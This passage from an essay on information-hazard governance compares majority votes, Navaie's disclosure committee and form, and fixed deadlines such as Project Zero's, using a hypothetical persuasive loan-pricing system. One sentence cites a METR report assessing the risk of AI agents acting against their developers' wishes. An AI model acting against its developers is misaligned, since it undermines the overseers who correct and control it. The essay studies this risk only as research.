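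They propose that groups defer to one another. The groups could do this by majority vote. In the example, a harmful publication would then require at least three of the five groups to be wrong at once, which has a probability of 3%. If the groups can't communicate, each can require a higher estimated value before publishing. If every group publishes only when its estimate is above 1, the chance of a harmful publication falls from 58% to 11%. If publication were instead beneficial, with a true value of +1, at least one of the five would still publish 97% of the time.

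Voting is difficult when the method's existence is secret, because a group that asks others whether they have found it too reveals part of the secret. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that such a group imagine the vote and publish only if it thinks most of the others would agree. They also ask whether the vote should include people the decision would affect. In the loan example, a vote among five lenders would leave out every borrower.

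Deferring to colleagues can also protect wrongdoing. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, and most people with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues reply that a wider vote might have supported him, and that people may be more likely to remember leaks that turned out well. Their rule is meant for people who are all acting for the common good. A lender's employee who finds that the company is using its "dangerous" method on its own customers has no reason to defer to the company.

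The curse works in reverse when any one person can block publication. If publishing is truly worth +1 and each of five people has a veto, the chance that at least one of them wrongly blocks it is again 58%. Conjecture's rule has this weakness, because every member of a secret project must agree before the project becomes more open.

### When one group's silence achieves little

Suppose one of the five groups has read about the curse and resolves never to publish. The other four still have a 50% chance of publishing between them. The silent group loses all the benefits of outside criticism, but its silence lowers the overall risk only from 58% to 50%. (The groups' errors probably aren't independent, since they read the same papers. If all five always made the same error, the risk would be 16%, and one group's silence would then make no difference at all, because the others would publish whenever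 it would have.)

In software security, several people can find the same kind of flaw independently, which makes it hard for any one of them to keep it secret. In spring 2026 the researcher Hyunwoo Kim found a serious flaw in Linux, called Dirty Frag, and agreed with the organisations that distribute Linux to keep it secret for five days while they prepared fixes. Other people had independently found the same kind of flaw, and they published it within hours, before any distributor had a fix ready. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* also describes a researcher who was the eleventh person in six weeks to report that an online shop would let anyone buy goods for nothing.

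A single publisher can also be enough to spread a beneficial method. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that if one state solves the alignment problem and shares its solution, other states will probably adopt it. A group that withholds a method out of deference to others should therefore be fairly sure that those others would think publication harmful.

### A committee, a form and a public log

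A shared procedure could make this deference mutual and put the decision before people with less to gain. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, July 2026), the most detailed proposal for alignment research, sets out a code of conduct that favours openness but allows exceptions for information hazards. Navaie worried that without rules for those exceptions, researchers would use them to hide whatever they liked.

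Under the code, each request to withhold something goes to a committee of at least three people: the lead researcher, a safety reviewer from outside the study and an outside expert in the subject. A company can replace the expert with its own safety team if the knowledge is proprietary, but it still needs a named outside reviewer for any claim that a method reduces catastrophic risk. When the claim will be used to justify a government decision or the release of a system, the code requires a standing body with recorded minutes, like the boards that approve medical experiments.

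The committee fills in and signs a form with five parts:

1. who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale;
2. how plausible the misuse is, and how much harm to expect;
3. whether redaction, controlled access or other measures would reduce the risk;
4. which level of disclosure applies;
5. a date or condition for considering wider release.

A missing part is a reason to refuse the restriction. The group then publishes a log entry giving the kinds of material withheld, the disclosure level, the date for reconsideration and the names of the committee members. Anyone can appeal on the grounds that the restriction is too broad, that the committee wasn't independent enough or that the secrecy has continued past the reconsideration date. A new committee then reviews the case, with at least half its members having had no part in the original decision.

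### Testing the procedure on the loan system

Suppose eight people have built the loan system and want to withhold all of it. The most likely misuser is a medium-sized lender that would change the system to serve its own profit instead of the borrower's interests. The form makes the team consider each component separately, and they can then choose one of the four disclosure levels for each.

| Level in Navaie's code | What it means | What the loan group might put there |
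|---|---|---|
| L0 | Public | The value function and the theorem about choosing messages |
| L1 | Public, with dangerous details removed | Test results, without the most effective messages |
| L2 | Shared with approved outsiders | The response model fitted to real borrowers |
| L3 | Announced now, released later | The program that fits such a model to customer records |

This is already a large improvement on withholding everything. Navaie compares the code to the rules for medicines, under which companies publish their trial plans and the harmful effects they found, but not how to make the drug.

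But all five parts of the form concern the danger of release and how to manage it, and none covers what outsiders would lose if they couldn't read the material. In the notation of the earlier calculation, the committee has to estimate u but not s. It also doesn't have to estimate how long the secret will last, so it could approve years of secrecy for something that rivals will find next month. Elsewhere, the code requires researchers to disclose financial interests, but the form has no question about who would profit from this particular restriction. Three more questions would fill these gaps.

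The voting rule matters too, and Navaie doesn't give one. Suppose each of the three members has a 16% chance of misjudging a dangerous method as safe. If any one of them can force publication by refusing to sign the restriction, the chance of releasing it by mistake is about 40%. If publication takes two votes, the chance is about 7%. A majority vote is equally good at preventing the opposite mistake, withholding something harmless. The members should write down their views before they discuss them. Otherwise the inventor, who knows the most, may persuade the other two to make the same mistake.

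The public log is harder for a small group to keep than for a large company. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' software, has kept a similar list since 2025. Willis (2025) explained that repairs were taking too long to reach companies that build on other firms' software. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* (2025) lists the firm, the product, the report date and the deadline. One entry shows only that the team reported something in Apple's "macOS Frameworks" on 30 October 2026. Attackers learn very little from this, because macOS is enormous. But if a group known for a single project logs "response model, withheld", its rivals learn what it has built and that it seems to work.

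A custodian could reduce this problem by publishing many groups' entries together and giving the groups' names only to regulators. But the public then couldn't judge whether the committee was independent, and critics would find it harder to appeal.

An outsider could at least state whether the missing material matters. METR assessed the risk of AI agents acting against their developers' wishes at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) begins by stating that, apart from cases noted in the text, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. The committee's outside members could make a similar statement in a log entry about whether the withheld material is important to the group's public claims about its method.

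### Fixed deadlines

Whittlestone and Ovadya divide release decisions into what to release, when, and to whom. They leave open which choice suits which research, but insist that a field must also settle who decides, by what process, and who manages and pays for that process. They hope that established institutions would stop laboratories from using misuse as an excuse to withhold research, and would ease the worry that secrecy concentrates power in a few rich groups. Brundage and colleagues had earlier imagined one such institution, which would hold a paper until safeguards existed while its authors kept the credit for being first.

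Navaie's procedure covers all three choices but leaves each one to a committee's judgement. In software security, disclosure deadlines fix the timing in advance. From 2021, Project Zero gave companies 90 days to repair a flaw and waited 30 days after a repair before publishing the details. It dropped the 30-day wait in November 2026. It now publishes 90 days after reporting a flaw, repaired or not, and will shorten this to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028, according to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026).

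The team shortened the deadline because AI makes it more likely that attackers will find the same flaw during the embargo, and because attackers can now turn a published fix into an attack almost immediately. The team also finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, so it has no time to negotiate over each one.

Anthropic made a similar change for flaws that its models find, with deadlines of 30 days for serious ones and 45 for the rest from January 2027. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* notes that the company will still negotiate over critical infrastructure and flaws that require a change to a technical standard. By contrast, OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) left timelines open-ended by default, because the company expected its models to find more complex flaws that would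 take longer to repair properly.

A fixed deadline has an advantage over a committee because the work is published unless someone acts to keep it secret longer. Under Navaie's rules, a restriction seems to continue past its date unless somebody contests it, so a group that wants to keep withholding its work benefits if everyone forgets.

Project Zero also doesn't let a flaw's severity affect the disclosure date. It reasons that severity changes how much damage attackers can do but not how likely they are to find the flaw, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028* reports. Inventors of an alignment method would probably want to keep the most dangerous parts secret for longest, but being more dangerous doesn't make those parts stay secret longer.

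### What should end secrecy when there is no patch?

A disclosure deadline pushes a software firm to repair a flaw. Publishing the response model on a fixed day would put no particular party under that pressure, because no firm can change borrowers' habits with a patch. Even Project Zero sometimes allows extra time for hardware flaws, as it did for the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown.

The other reason for a deadline still applies, because a secret that others have probably found protects few people. In the earlier model, if outsiders together have a chance kp of finding the method each month, rediscovery becomes as likely as not after about

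0.69/(kp) months

If one outside group has a 1% chance each month of rediscovering a withheld program, the chance that it has done so reaches 50% after 69 months, or nearly six years. At 5% a month, this takes 14 months, and with ten groups at 5% each, it takes about six weeks until at least one has probably succeeded. A committee could use this estimate to set a date when secrecy lapses unless a new committee renews it and gives new reasons. Automatic publication would be too risky, since one quiet discoverer is less dangerous than every fraudster having the program.

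Some events should bring the release date forward. Once another group has published an equivalent method, withholding it protects little, and Project Zero makes an exception to its deadline for this. Evidence that somebody is already using the method on people is also a reason to release at least enough for those people to recognise it. Anthropic allows only seven days for software flaws that attackers are exploiting.

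Public methods may also catch up gradually. Suppose the secret response model predicts 80% of borrowers' choices and the best public one predicts 65%. The committee could agree in advance to release the secret model once the gap falls below 3 percentage points. An independent tester would have to measure the gap, because the owner has an interest in finding a large one.

The nearest equivalent to a patch is a defence that works well enough. In Orchinik and Rand's experiments, warnings roughly halved the effect of persuasive chatbots, but those chatbots didn't use the withheld method. The committee would have to test a warning against that method and decide beforehand how much protection is enough. It would also need evidence that lenders or banks were showing the warning to borrowers.

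Finally, the group should have to justify its secrecy again before it releases the system to the public. An undiscovered mistake harms few people while the method is only a research project, but many more once a million borrowers depend on it. At that point, a restriction that made sense in the laboratory may do more harm than good.

### Delay, leaks and groups that refuse

Any procedure takes time, and AI research moves quickly. A committee that met after two months would have been almost too late for Google's circuits, which stayed secret for 63 days. But the material can stay private while the committee considers it, so the main effect of delay is that outsiders read it later. When the work is harmless, that delay has no benefit. Navaie therefore asks much less of early, exploratory research. Whittlestone and Ovadya suggest assessing the risk when a project begins, though they acknowledge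 that this is difficult for methods with many possible uses.

Fixed deadlines avoid delay but shift the burden to other people. Firms told Project Zero that shorter deadlines might force them to fix the flaws it reported before more serious ones. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins warned that software maintainers would "burn out and give up", according to ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*.

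Committee members, like other reviewers, can leak. With the 1% monthly chances used earlier for leaks and rediscovery, the eight-person loan group's secret would last about 11 months on average. Adding two outside committee members would reduce this to about 9 months, and an appeal that brought in two more would reduce it to under 8. That is a real but modest loss in exchange for having somebody other than the inventors check the decision. The committee could make the loss smaller by reading a description of the response model instead of receiving the model itself.

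The hardest objection is that a private group can ignore all of this. Navaie accepts that a laboratory that is alone in adopting the code pays for reviews and paperwork that its competitors avoid, and proposes three ways to change the incentives. Conferences and journals could reject important safety claims that don't meet the code. Funders could set aside 5% to 10% of their safety research budgets for attempts to refute prominent claims. Regulators and government buyers could make compliance a condition of approval or purchase.

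These measures would affect groups that want to publish, need grants or sell to careful customers. They wouldn't affect a rich company that uses an unpublished method on its own website, unless the law required it to account for the systems it uses on the public. A company could also comply only in appearance, with a friendly committee and a well-written form. Navaie proposes random audits and a lottery to choose which major claims outsiders must verify, but admits that rich organisations could still produce convincing paperwork with little substance.

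Nobody seems to have tried the procedure yet. Navaie tested the code's scoring system on eight published alignment papers, and a second person who scored three of them mostly agreed. This shows that people can apply the scoring system fairly consistently, but not that a committee would make good decisions about what to withhold. Navaie calls the code a well-specified proposal but not yet a "validated intervention". A funder could start with a small trial in which several groups spend a year logging what they withhold, and a new committee then judges the same cases without seeing the original decisions.
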